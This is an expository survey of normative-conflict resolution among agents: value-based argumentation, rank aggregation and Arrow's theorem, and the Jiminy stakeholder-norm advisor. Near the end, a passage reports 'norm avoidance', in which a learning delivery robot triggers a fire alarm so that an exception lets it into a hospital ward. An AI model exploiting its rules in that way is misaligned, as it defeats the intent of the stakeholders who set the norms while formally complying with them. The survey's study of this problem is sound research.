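If none of these policies applies, Vasconcelos and colleagues' default narrows whichever rule the program loads second, so what happens to the man would depend on which rule loads first.

Santos and colleagues describe a system by Şensoy and colleagues that restricts two of the principles for this reason. The system compares dates only when the same authority issued both norms, since dates can be misleading otherwise, and uses specificity only within one organisation. These restrictions are sensible, but they leave conflicts between organisations unresolved.

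Ignoring them can make matters worse. Suppose the command ranks authority first and uses date when authority gives no answer. Three rules specify where to take a patient:

- The hospital's board said in 2020 to keep him where he is.
- The fire service said in 2021 to carry him to the street.
- A ward manager at the hospital said in 2022 to carry him to the ward.

The board's rule prevails over the ward manager's because the board outranks the manager. The manager's rule prevails over the fire service's because it is newer, and the fire service's rule prevails over the board's for the same reason. Each comparison seems reasonable, but the three rules form a loop of odd length, so Oren and colleagues' method would drop them all and leave the robots with no instructions.

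Some methods rank the organisations. In work by Li that Santos and colleagues describe, a designer ranks several institutions, and a learning program rewrites the lower-ranked institution's rules with as few changes as possible. Li assumes that the institutions fall under a common scheme of governance, so somebody has the authority to rank them. A method that needs such a ranking can't settle a dispute between the hospital and the fire service over which of them should be in charge, because the ranking must be decided first.

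A single agent can settle a conflict with its own ranking, as Alice does. Santos and colleagues mention a similar case by Cholvy and Cuppens, in which a Christian soldier is ordered to kill, and whether the role of Christian or soldier ranks higher may depend on the individual. But suppose the hospital's robot ranks the hospital first and the fire service's robot ranks the fire service first. Each now has a consistent set of norms, but one refuses to move the man and the other insists on it. The normative conflict within each robot has become a disagreement between them, and it still takes both to shift the rubble.

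A program can still help by showing the parties what they would have to change. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' main example, the commander of team A must evacuate stranded aid workers, but bad weather has grounded the team's helicopters. Team B could fly instead if team A shared its aerial intelligence, but team A's rules forbid that. The program finds two possible exceptions. One allows a flight to the workers' location despite the weather, and the other allows team A to share information about that location with one contact in team B. The program wisely leaves the choice to team A, because an exception to the flying ban would permit the flight without making it safe. Both bans are team A's own, however, so the commander doesn't need team B's consent to change either one.

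When the rules belong to different parties, the parties can settle a conflict by agreement instead of by rank. Santos and colleagues describe an approach by Kollingbaum and others in which the parties renegotiate the norms in their contracts. They can widen an obligation so that there are more ways to fulfil it, narrow a prohibition, or add a temporary permission that overrides it. The fire service might agree to wait ten minutes for a doctor, or the hospital might approve in advance certain ways of moving patients. Each service would usually prefer the other to make the larger change, so they have to bargain over how to rewrite the rules.

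## How can agents argue when they rank values differently?

Before bargaining over whose rule should change, the two services could explain what their rules are for. The hospital's ban protects patients from injury, and the fire service's duty protects everyone in the building from the water. Each service can accept the other's reason and still think its own matters more.

The philosopher Chaïm Perelman held that people can disagree about a decision without anyone having made a mistake in logic or calculation. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* builds a formal method on this idea. As in the tax debate, two sides can accept each other's arguments and still disagree, because they rank the values behind those arguments differently.

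### When an attack succeeds

A value-based argumentation framework adds values and audiences to Dung's graph of arguments and attacks. An audience is one agent's ranking of the values. Formally, the framework is ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩, where AR is the set of arguments, V the set of values, val(A) the value that argument A promotes, and P the set of audiences.

Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank the value B promotes above the value A promotes. The attack therefore succeeds even if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values.

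To work out an audience's position, a program deletes the failed attacks and then builds the grounded extension as before, starting from the unattacked arguments. Bench-Capon shows that this gives exactly one preferred extension if the audience ranks all the values and every cycle of attacks involves at least two values. In such a cycle, at least one argument attacks another with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle.

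The rescue robots' original dispute, over whether to free the man or the three, was a cycle of this kind. If the hospital's robot ranks urgent need above the number of lives saved and the fire service's robot has the opposite ranking, the first accepts only the argument for freeing the man and the second accepts only the argument for freeing the three. The rankings give each robot a definite answer and explain why the two disagree, but they don't settle the dispute.

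### A conclusion that survives either ranking

Sometimes agents with opposite rankings should accept the same argument. Suppose two people are trapped in the room below the robots, and there are three arguments about what to do:

- X: Cut through the floor, because that is the quickest way to reach them. (Value: life)
- Y: Don't cut through the floor, because it could fall on them. (Value: life)
- Z: Prop up the floor first, because the owner's building should not suffer avoidable damage. (Value: property)

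Y attacks X. X attacks Z, because propping up the floor takes time that the people may not have. Z attacks Y, because a propped floor is unlikely to fall. In Dung's framework, a cycle of three leaves nothing to accept. With values, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Step | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the failed attack | Z on Y | X on Z |
| Accept the unattacked argument | Y | Z |
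| Delete the argument it defeats | X | Y |
| Accept what is left | Z | X |
| Final position | Y and Z | X and Z |

Two robots with opposite rankings would still disagree about cutting through the floor, but both should accept that it needs propping up.

Bench-Capon proves that this happens in every three-argument cycle with two values. The argument whose value differs from the other two always stands. If its value ranks higher, the attack on it fails. If its value ranks lower, its own attack fails, so its target survives and defeats its attacker.

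### Agreeing without settling the ranking

Bench-Capon sorts arguments into three groups:

- *Objectively acceptable* arguments stand under every ranking. Agents can agree on them immediately and leave their values unsettled.
- *Subjectively acceptable* arguments stand under some rankings but not others. Agents who disagree about one of these can both be reasonable, and to agree they need a change of ranking or a new argument.
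- *Indefensible* arguments stand under no ranking. Their supporters should drop them whatever they value.

"Objectively" here means only that the ranking makes no difference. It doesn't mean that the argument is true.

With more than two values, agents can often agree after settling only part of the ranking. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, give the example of a city development project with six arguments. Argument a attacks d and e, b attacks a, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c. Three values have six possible rankings:

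| Argument | Value | When it stands |
|---|---|---|
| a | Sustainability | Only if traffic ranks first, the economy second and sustainability last |
| b | Sustainability | Under the other five rankings |
| c | Economy | If the economy ranks above traffic |
| d | Economy | If traffic ranks above the economy |
| e, f | Traffic | Always |

Two planners who both rank the economy last accept exactly the same arguments (b, d, e and f), even if one ranks sustainability first and the other ranks traffic first. They therefore don't need to settle which of those two values matters more. The table also shows that people don't always accept the arguments that promote their favourite value. Argument a promotes sustainability, but only someone who ranks sustainability last accepts it.

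### Hal takes Carla's insulin

Bench-Capon applies the method to a moral problem from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
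| a: People may use others' property to save their own lives. | Life | d, f |
| b: People who infringe someone's property rights must compensate them. | Property | a, e |
| c: Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay. | Life | b |
| d: Even starvation is no defence against a charge of theft. | Property | c |
| e: Hal is endangering Carla by using her insulin. | Life | a |
| f: Nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's. | Life | c |

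Argument b attacks e because Hal can remove the danger to Carla by replacing the insulin.

Suppose life ranks above property. The attacks by b and d then fail, because b and d promote property and all their targets promote life. Nothing else attacks e, so e stands and defeats a. With a defeated, d and f stand. Then f defeats c, so b stands too. The final position is b, d, e and f.

If property ranks above life, c's attack on b and a's attack on d both fail, so b and d stand. They defeat a, c and e, and f stands because its only attacker has been defeated. The final position is b, d and f.

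So b, d and f are objectively acceptable, e is subjectively acceptable, and a and c are indefensible. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. Ranking life above property doesn't excuse Hal from paying, because Carla's life is at stake too.

This agreement depends on e. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, e no longer applies and the outcome depends on the ranking. People who put life first accept a and c, so Hal owes nothing, while people who put property first accept b, d and f. Bench-Capon then adds three arguments: that another diabetic may depend on Carla's stock, that Carla has plenty, and that Hal can't know she does. With these included, both groups again accept b, d and f.

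### Choosing an argument to add

Bench-Capon also gives rules for finding which new argument would produce the result a speaker wants. The rules cover disputes with two values and rely on chains. A chain is a series of arguments with the same value in which each attacks the next. If the first argument in a chain stands, so do the third and fifth, while the second and fourth fall. If something defeats the first, the pattern reverses. An argument's status therefore depends on its position in its chain and on whether the chains that attack it have an odd or even number of arguments.

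| Aim | Argument to add |
|---|---|
| Make an objectively acceptable argument indefensible | One with the same value that attacks it directly |
| Make an objectively acceptable argument depend on the ranking | One with the other value that attacks the start of its chain |
| Make an indefensible argument objectively acceptable | One with the same value that attacks an odd-numbered argument earlier in its chain |

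The value a new argument promotes matters as much as the argument it attacks. Suppose Carla's lawyer wants to defend b, the duty to compensate, against c, the plea of poverty. Argument d attacks c but does not help, because it promotes property. Anyone who ranks life first will disregard d, and anyone who ranks property first already rejects c's attack on b. The lawyer needs a life-based reply such as f, which c's supporters cannot dismiss by appealing to the importance of life.

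This is good advice for a negotiator, who may otherwise keep repeating the arguments that convinced their own side. But the other side can follow the same rules, so an addition may only prompt them to make another.

### Finding the point of disagreement

These methods start with a finished list of arguments. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, supply a template for building arguments about what to do:

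1. In the current circumstances R
2. we should perform action A
3. to reach new circumstances S
4. which will realise goal G
5. which will promote value V.

Separating results, goals and values is useful because each leaves different alternatives open. Suppose someone in Liverpool plans to catch the 1.30 train to London, where a friend is about to leave for Australia. If the traveller only needs to be in London by 4.30, driving might do as well. If the goal is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow Airport instead. If the value is friendship, a phone call and an apology may be enough. Parties who explain their values as well as their demands may therefore find more ways to agree.

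Atkinson and colleagues list 16 ways to attack an argument of this form and sort them by what the parties would have to resolve.

| What is in dispute? | Number of attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | 4 | The circumstances are different; the action would not have that result |
| What is best | 7 | Another action would achieve the same goal; this one has bad side effects or rules out something better |
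| How to represent the problem | 5 | The parties recognise different possible results, goals or values |

Suppose the hospital's robot argues that a man has a crushed chest (R), so the robots should free him (A). He would then be out within the hour (S), which would get the sickest patient treated (G) and serve urgent need (V). If the fire service's robot replies that the man is already dead, they disagree about R and should look for evidence. If it replies that freeing him would prevent them from saving three others, they disagree about what is best, and more evidence about the man won't help. The parties must agree on the earlier steps before they discuss the later ones, so the exchange should reveal the first step they disagree on.

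The third category is less satisfactory because it includes denying that a value is worth promoting at all, which can be a deeper normative disagreement than ranking it lower. Someone who sees no good in enterprise disagrees with someone who does about more than how to describe the tax debate.

Atkinson and colleagues built a program that let two people argue in this way, but it was hard to use without knowing the theory, and an uncooperative player could stall the discussion. A later version of the scheme adds a seventeenth question, whether other agents might act in a way that changes the result.

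### When the ranking decides the policy

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, use the scheme to compare ways for the British government to reduce road deaths. Speed cameras would save lives but intrude on privacy, which counts against freedom. Educating motorists would also save lives but strain the budget. If we assume that motorists would slow down and that slower driving would prevent deaths, the policy depends on the ranking:

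| Ranking, highest first | Policy |
|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom | Install cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life | Do nothing |
| Freedom, life, budget | Educate motorists |

The chapter pairs education with a ranking that puts budget above life, but under the chapter's own rules, education would then be unacceptable because of its cost. If life ranks above budget and privacy, either policy is acceptable, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon favour education because it leaves privacy intact.

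Facts can change the reason for a policy without changing the policy. If motorists ignored the cameras, a government with the first ranking would still install them, but to help its budget rather than to save lives. Two ministers could therefore agree on installing cameras while disagreeing about whether motorists would ignore them.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish two kinds of discussion between parties who rank values differently. In persuasion, only the listener's ranking counts, so the persuader should learn it and choose arguments that succeed under it. In deliberation, neither party can impose a ranking, and they need one that everyone can accept. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies another option, which is to merge the parties' rankings.

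### How hard is it to find common ground?

For a single ranking, a program can find the accepted arguments quickly. To check whether an argument is accepted under every ranking, it may have to try them all. With k values there are k! rankings, which is 2 for two values but 3,628,800 for ten.

Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument stands under at least one ranking is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it stands under every ranking is co-NP-complete. There is therefore probably no fast method that works in every case. In practice this often doesn't matter, because many disputes involve only two values, so the arguments need to be evaluated only twice, once under each ranking.

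A program can sometimes work backwards from the argument instead of trying every ranking. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with argument a in the city project:

1. Argument b attacks a and shares its value, so that attack always succeeds. Only d can defeat b, and it does so only if the economy ranks above sustainability.
2. Argument c attacks d and shares its value. Only f can defeat c, and it does so only if traffic ranks above the economy.
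3. Nothing attacks f, so the search ends with the ranking traffic, economy, sustainability.

A persuader could use this method to find out what a listener would have to value to agree. Each step here had only one possible defence, but steps in a larger dispute can have many, and the search may then become very slow.

Dunne had conjectured that the two problems would be easy if no value had more than two arguments, or if few attacks connected arguments with the same value. Kim and colleagues disproved both conjectures. The problems remain hard even if each value has at most two arguments and only one attack connects arguments that share a value. But Kim and colleagues also found three kinds of framework that a program can handle efficiently:

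- Each value has at most two arguments, and the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. A debate in which each side attacks only the other's arguments has this shape.
- The graph is nearly a tree (technically, it has bounded treewidth) after we draw a line between any two arguments that attack each other or share a value.
- Each value has a limited number of arguments, and the graph showing which values' arguments attack which is nearly a tree.

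The extra lines in the second case matter because a change in the ranking can affect distant arguments that share a value. Without those lines, the problem can be hard even when the graph is a tree, if three arguments share some of the values.

### One value for each argument

Bench-Capon gives each argument exactly one value, which can produce odd results. In the insulin case, b promotes property as a reason for Hal to pay for what he took. But b promotes life as a reply to the worry about Carla, since replacing her insulin keeps her safe. Because Bench-Capon labels b "property", people who rank life first must accept that Hal is endangering Carla even if he replaces her insulin.

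Relabelling b as "life" fixes this. Argument e is then rejected under both rankings, and b, d and f are still accepted, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the label. The robots' agreement about the floor depends more on the labels. If we decide that propping up the floor promotes life, all three arguments share a value, every attack succeeds, and the robots can't accept any of the arguments.

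*Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the method so that an argument can promote several values. Atkinson and colleagues instead write a separate argument for each goal and value, which makes the labels clearer but the list longer.

Deleting failed attacks also creates a problem, because it lets an audience accept both an argument and its attacker. For example, the robot that ranks property first accepts both X and Z, although X attacks Z. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) instead reverses a failed attack, so that the target defeats the attacker. In the floor example, the robot that ranks life first would then accept only Y and the other would accept only Z, so they would no longer accept any argument in common. In the insulin case, people who rank life first would no longer accept b unless we relabeled it as "life". Agents would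 therefore need to agree on how to treat failed attacks before they could agree on which conclusions are objectively acceptable.

### An agreed list of arguments

The method also assumes that the parties agree on which arguments exist and which attack which. Bench-Capon shows how much this matters by analysing the insulin case differently in *Persuasion in Practical Argument*. In that version, compensation is a separate argument against the complaint about Carla's property rights, and Hal has checked that she has plenty of insulin.

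The results are almost the reverse of the earlier ones. Hal's right to take the insulin now holds whether life or property ranks higher, but his duty to compensate Carla depends on the ranking. The difference comes partly from the new fact about her supply and partly from how Bench-Capon divides the case into arguments. Two mediators who divide the same case differently could therefore use the same method and report different points of agreement.

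Bench-Capon treats "fact" as a special value that every audience must rank first. Otherwise, people could dismiss evidence by ranking life or property above truth. If the facts are uncertain, the person being persuaded can believe whichever version suits them. He therefore recommends settling factual disputes before trying to persuade anyone about values.

Later work also lets agents argue about the value labels. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) models arguments about whether accepting something would promote or demote a value. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) records differences over what counts as fulfilling a goal or promoting a value. These additions help when both parties want fairness but mean different things by it.

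### Strict rankings

A ranking of values doesn't account for how much of each is at stake. If life ranks above property, an argument about a tiny risk to life can survive an objection about the loss of a whole town's homes, though few people reason this way consistently.

The Ultimatum Game, which economists use to study take-it-or-leave-it offers, shows how a fixed ranking of values can fail to explain a choice. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a finding that about half of responders reject offers below 30% of the total. A responder who always ranked money above equality would accept any positive offer, and one who always ranked equality above money would reject everything except an even split. Neither ranking explains someone who accepts 40% but rejects 20%. Atkinson and Bench-Capon deal with this by giving each responder a threshold below which an offer feels insulting and threatens their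 contentment. This is plausible, but the responder's choice then depends largely on the threshold, which isn't part of the ranking.

People can also give reasons for their rankings. Someone might put life above property because people can replace lost property. Sanjay Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks can represent such reasoning because they let arguments attack other attacks as well as other arguments. The argument "life matters more than property" can then block a property-based attack on a life-based argument. But "property matters more than life" is also an argument, and the two attack each other just as the robots' original arguments did. The parties can discuss the ranking, but they still need a reason to prefer one side.

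Value rankings may also change with the circumstances. During an emergency, an argument about safety might defeat one about cost, but during routine planning it might not. *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) presents a test for whether changes in value rankings can explain why an attack by one argument on another succeeds in some contexts and fails in others. The test takes a record of which attacks succeed in each context and looks for one set of value labels for the arguments, with a ranking of the values for each context, that would reproduce the record exactly.

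Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x, and in one context all three attacks succeed. The three arguments must then share a value, because otherwise at least one attack would fail. If x's attack on y fails in another context, no value labels can fit the record, because attacks between arguments with the same value never fail. The test keeps merging arguments that must share a value until it finds a contradiction or a set of labels that works. It can check a thousand arguments and 100,000 attacks across 20 contexts in five seconds.

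The same test could help diagnose disagreements if we treat each agent as a context. Value rankings could explain the agents' disagreement only if the record passed. Sadowski and Chudziak found that 55% of random records with three arguments passed for one context and 10.5% for two. With five arguments and two contexts, only 0.003% passed. A record of even moderate size is therefore unlikely to fit a value-based explanation by chance. However, real disputes are not random, so these figures don't show how often values explain them.

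### Partial agreement and control of the agenda

Agents may not need to agree on every argument before they act. In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) measure how close a group is to agreement. They compare two positions by the share of arguments that are accepted in both or rejected in both.

In one example, three agents consider arguments a, b, c and d. Their rankings lead them to accept {a, d}, {b, d} and {a, c, d}. If the group adopts {a, d}, it matches the first agent's position on all four arguments, the second's on two and the third's on three. No other choice would match the least satisfied agent's position on more than half the arguments. Kampik and Nieves calculate that this would rise to three quarters if the value that b promotes played no part in the dispute. A mediator could use such calculations to decide which value to discuss first. However, the measure counts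 all the arguments equally, and matching on three minor points may not make up for differing on the decision itself.

An agent that can't change how others rank values may still be able to choose which values are considered. In *Choosing the Lens*, Sadowski and Chudziak consider a team that wants approval for a change to a software service. Reviewers might judge the change on performance, reliability or cost. The team can't alter how the reviewers rank them, but it may influence who takes part in the review.

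In one example, an argument for a proposal faces an objection from the same perspective. The only argument that could defeat this objection also attacks the proposal, so the proposal fails under every ranking. If the sponsor keeps that perspective out of the review, even though the sponsor's own argument comes from it, the objection loses its force. Another argument then counters the remaining attack, and the proposal succeeds.

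Sadowski and Chudziak prove that deciding whether such a move exists is NP-complete. This difficulty offers little protection in a small dispute, where there are only a few perspectives to try. Agents that expect to disagree about values should therefore agree in advance on which considerations everyone must hear. Sadowski and Chudziak's model lets them do this with a list of mandatory perspectives that the sponsor cannot remove.

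## Can the norms of several parties be combined into one decision?

Agents may have to act together even if they have heard the same arguments and still rank values differently. One option is to merge their norms into a single decision without asking anyone to change their mind. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi) compares two ways of doing this.

One way to combine the agents' norms is to merge their rankings and then work out which attacks between arguments succeed under the merged ranking. The other is to merge their graphs of successful attacks, for example by keeping every attack that most of them accept. Merging graphs requires less information, which helps if people will say which objections they accept but not what their priorities are.

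### Should the city ban diesel cars?

In their main example, a panel of three experts considers seven arguments.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Ban diesel cars. | Environment | |
| B: Artisans can't afford to replace their cars. | Social fairness | A |
| C: The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans. | Social fairness | B |
| D: Electric cars need too many new charging stations. | Infrastructure | A |
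| E: The city can build some charging stations. | Infrastructure | D |
| F: The city can't afford any extra costs. | Economic viability | C, E, G |
| G: Health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend whatever it takes. | Environment | F |

The panel can merge its rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each value one point for every other value an expert ranks below it.

| Expert's ranking, highest first | Economy | Fairness | Environment | Infrastructure |
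|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2: economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3: fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | **7** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

Under the merged ranking, nothing defeats F, the argument about costs. F defeats C, so the city can't subsidise the artisans' cars. That leaves nothing to defeat B, and B defeats A, so the panel rejects the ban. Merging the graphs by majority gives the same successful attacks and the same decision.

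Two of the three experts support the ban, but the panel rejects it when it votes on each argument. Expert 2 thinks the environment matters more than the burden on artisans. Expert 3 thinks the artisans matter more, but would subsidise their cars whatever the cost. The ban fails because a majority (Experts 1 and 3) accepts the objection about artisans and a majority (Experts 1 and 2) thinks a subsidy is too expensive. Theorists call this a discursive dilemma, in which a group's views on the reasons conflict with its view on the conclusion. The panel first has to decide whether to vote on the arguments or on the ban.

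Expert 2 can also get her way by lying. If she ranks the environment first, followed by the economy, infrastructure and fairness, the totals become 6 for the economy, 5 for the environment, 4 for fairness and 3 for infrastructure. The merged ranking then matches her honest one, and the panel supports the ban.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Her lie works because of a general weakness in the Borda rule. She ranks the environment above fairness in both her honest and her false ranking, and the other two experts don't change their rankings. The panel still switches the order of the two because she has changed where she ranks other values relative to them.

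In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that avoiding this weakness has a high price. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into one collective ranking, and two conditions that such a rule might meet:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone ranks one value above another, so does the group.
- *Independence*: the group's order for two values depends only on how each person orders those two.

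If there are at least three values, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, which always copy one particular person's ranking.

Deciding each pair of values by majority vote might seem to be a counterexample. It meets both conditions and nobody is a dictator, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three agents rank safety, cost and privacy as follows:

- Agent 1: safety, cost, privacy
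- Agent 2: privacy, safety, cost
- Agent 3: cost, privacy, safety

Two of the three agents rank safety above cost, two rank cost above privacy, and two rank privacy above safety, so the group's preferences form a loop.

Merging graphs can run into the same loop. Suppose the safety argument attacks the privacy argument, the privacy argument attacks the cost argument, and the cost argument attacks the safety argument. If each agent accepts only one of these attacks, and each accepts a different one, no attack has a majority. The merged graph then contains no attacks, so the group accepts all three arguments. No ranking of the values could justify this, because making all three attacks fail would require a circular ranking.

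Lisowski and colleagues prove that changing the majority threshold doesn't solve the problem, then use Arrow's theorem to derive a broader result. Suppose every agent's graph comes from the same arguments and value labels, and the merged graph must be one that some ranking of those values could produce. Any merging rule that guarantees this must violate unanimity (keeping every attack that all the agents accept) or independence (deciding whether to keep each attack based only on who accepts it), or be a dictatorship. The proof uses three arguments with different values that all attack each other. Each agent's complete ranking can then be read from its graph, so a merging rule that met all the conditions would also give a ranking rule of the kind Arrow proved impossible.

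Merging the rankings directly avoids this problem, since the result always comes from a ranking. But the second impossibility result shows that, unless the rule violates unanimity or is a dictatorship, the group's decision can change even when the agents accept exactly the same attacks as before.

The diesel debate is one of these cases. No argument about fairness attacks one about infrastructure, or vice versa, so Expert 2 accepts the same attacks whichever of those values she ranks higher. If she ranks infrastructure higher, the Borda totals for fairness and the environment are tied at 4. When the tie-break favours the environment, B no longer defeats A and the panel supports the ban. The decision then depends on how she ranks fairness against infrastructure, a comparison that never came up in the debate. This can't happen when there are only two values, or when every pair of values has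 at least one attack between their arguments.

Lisowski and colleagues propose a third method that combines the other two:

1. Each agent submits a graph of the attacks it accepts.
2. For each graph, a fixed procedure picks a ranking of values that would produce it.
3. A rule such as Borda merges these rankings.
4. The merged ranking determines which attacks succeed.

The result always has a justification in terms of values, and nobody has to reveal a ranking. But several rankings may fit the same graph. In the diesel debate, whoever writes the procedure for choosing among them could determine whether the city bans diesel cars. If there are at least four values, the decision can also depend on which value labels we give the arguments, so someone must fix those in advance too. Once the procedure and labels are fixed, the method satisfies unanimity or independence if the rule that merges the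 rankings does, but by Arrow's theorem it cannot satisfy both without a dictator.

### A smart home with three sets of norms

The experts differed only in how they ranked values. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a program for parties that also have different rules. In the paper's example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

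Three stakeholders supply norms:

- The *family's* norms are to tell the parents about a child's bad behaviour and, once they know, not to call the police.
- The *manufacturer's* norms are to do good to its customers, obey the law, and not report customers to the police unless the law requires it.
- The *law's* norms are that a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally and that the police should be told about illegal behaviour.

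The teenager, as a member of the family, adds that smoking for medical reasons isn't illegal. The program builds five arguments from these norms and data from the home's sensors.

| Argument | Source | Values | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Don't call the police, because the parents will know. | Parents | Health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
| B: Call the police, because this is illegal. | Law | Health, legality | A, C |
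| C: Don't call the police, because that would harm a customer. | Manufacturer | Customers' good, privacy | B |
| D: Medical use isn't illegal. | Teenager | | B |
| E: This use is recreational. | Sensors | | D |

E defeats D, which leaves two preferred extensions (the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves). {B, E} supports calling the police, and {A, C, E} opposes it. If the use were medical, E would not apply and D would defeat B, so everyone could accept that the home should not call the police.

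To choose between them, the program compares the values that each set promotes. Liao and colleagues assume the ranking legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health. The set {B, E} promotes legality and health, and {A, C, E} promotes everything except legality. The program still needs a principle for comparing sets of values, and they consider two:

- Under the *democratic* principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high.
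- Under the *elitist* principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains some value that ranks no higher than any of its own.

When the ranking is complete, as it is here, the democratic principle simply compares the highest value in each set and the elitist principle compares the lowest, so the names are rather misleading.

Under the democratic principle, {B, E} wins because it contains legality, and the home calls the police. Under the elitist principle, the sets are tied because health is the lowest value in both, so the program returns no answer.

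Both principles ignore most of the values. Under the democratic principle, the family and manufacturer could add any number of lower-ranked values without changing the result. The elitist principle can even penalise people for giving more reasons. If the parents had not mentioned health, their side would have won, because its lowest value would have been customers' good, which ranks above health.

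Liao and colleagues leave open how to choose the ranking of values. They expect certification authorities to provide rankings for some systems, and suggest that users could set their own where little can go wrong. They also point out that the last party to submit its norms may have an unfair advantage, because it can tailor them to everyone else's.

### Ranking the stakeholders only as a last resort

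A later version of the program reduces the need for a ranking. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, don't want to decide moral questions by majority vote or always put the same stakeholder first. Their program checks whether the stakeholders' own recommendations conflict. If they do, it tries three remedies in order:

1. Put all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph and see which ones survive.
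2. Combine the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
3. Apply rules that determine which stakeholder takes priority in the current situation.

One example is a smart speaker that overhears evidence of a serious threat to the public. The legal norms are that the speaker must comply with the law and that companies doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The user wants the speaker to protect privacy but to report serious threats. The manufacturer wants it to collect data about threats without asking permission.

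| Stage | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission. |
| Arguments combined | *Either* collect data without permission and report the threat, *or* protect privacy. |
| Norms combined | *Either* comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat, *or* collect data without permission and report the threat, *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy. |
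| Stakeholders ranked | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat. |

Combining the arguments reduces the number of conflicting pairs of duties from three to two, but only because the duty to comply with the law is dropped. The manufacturer's argument for collecting data defeats that duty, and the paper's list of conflicts includes no attack in the other direction. Fewer conflicts therefore don't always mean a better compromise.

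Combining the norms raises the number of conflicts from two to five. One of the manufacturer's norms is that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. Together with the law's norm about the GDPR, this creates a duty that neither stakeholder's norms produced alone. In a variant of the example where the law instead permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy, combining the norms removes every conflict.

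In the original example, the program has to rank the stakeholders. The law takes priority over the manufacturer when a device collects user data. It takes priority over the user when there is a serious threat; otherwise the user takes priority. A stakeholder can't trigger a ranking in its own favour just by giving its opinion of the situation, which is a sensible safeguard. However, Liao and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the priority rules. If the rules don't settle the matter, the program may leave the choice to the device.

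Designers can also stop the process early. A self-driving car might use the best recommendation available when time runs out. In sensitive cases, the stakeholders might prefer to stop at the first stage that removes all the conflicts, so that the program doesn't favour anyone unnecessarily.

Jiminy relies on norms and exceptions that someone has written down, and it works poorly when the consequences of an action are uncertain. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz combines it with an agent that learns by trial and error. Advisers representing the stakeholders argue about whether each norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns to do its task while respecting the norms that apply. Since people find it hard to list every exception, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons for and against applying a norm.

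Learning creates a new problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, because an agent may learn to escape a norm by making an exception apply. For example, a delivery robot that may enter a hospital ward only when the fire alarm is ringing could learn to set off the alarm. It would break none of the agreed rules about entering the ward, but no stakeholder would want this. The thesis proposes ways to discourage such behaviour, but a group that merges its norms still has to consider how an agent could exploit the exceptions.

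### Voting, adding or bargaining

The programs above work on arguments. Philosophers have developed other methods, mostly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. These methods need only each theory's assessment of the options, and we can apply them to a group by replacing a person's confidence in each theory with the share of people who hold it.

In a *moral parliament*, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021) recommend proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Another method is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness* by scoring how strongly each view favours each option, weighting each score by the person's confidence in that view, and choosing the option with the highest total.

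Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, considers both as ways to decide what AI systems should aim for when people disagree. He argues that they fail to select attractive compromises when these are available, and proposes a method based on bargaining theory instead.

Suppose a town must choose how its smart homes respond to a teenager's marijuana. Sixty percent of residents put the law first and 40% put privacy first. They score the options as follows:

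| | Call the police | Tell only the parents | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law first (60%) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Privacy first (40%) | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Both groups like telling the parents nearly as much as their favourite option. If delegates in a parliament vote for their favourites, calling the police wins under majority voting. Under proportional chances voting, it wins 60% of the time and doing nothing wins the other 40%, so the average score is 6 for the law-first group and 4 for the privacy-first group. Telling the parents would give both groups 8.

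Delegates to the parliament could reach a compromise if they were allowed to negotiate before they vote. Both sides prefer telling the parents over holding the lottery, so they might all agree to vote for telling them. The compromise would then come from bargaining, with the vote serving mainly as a threat.

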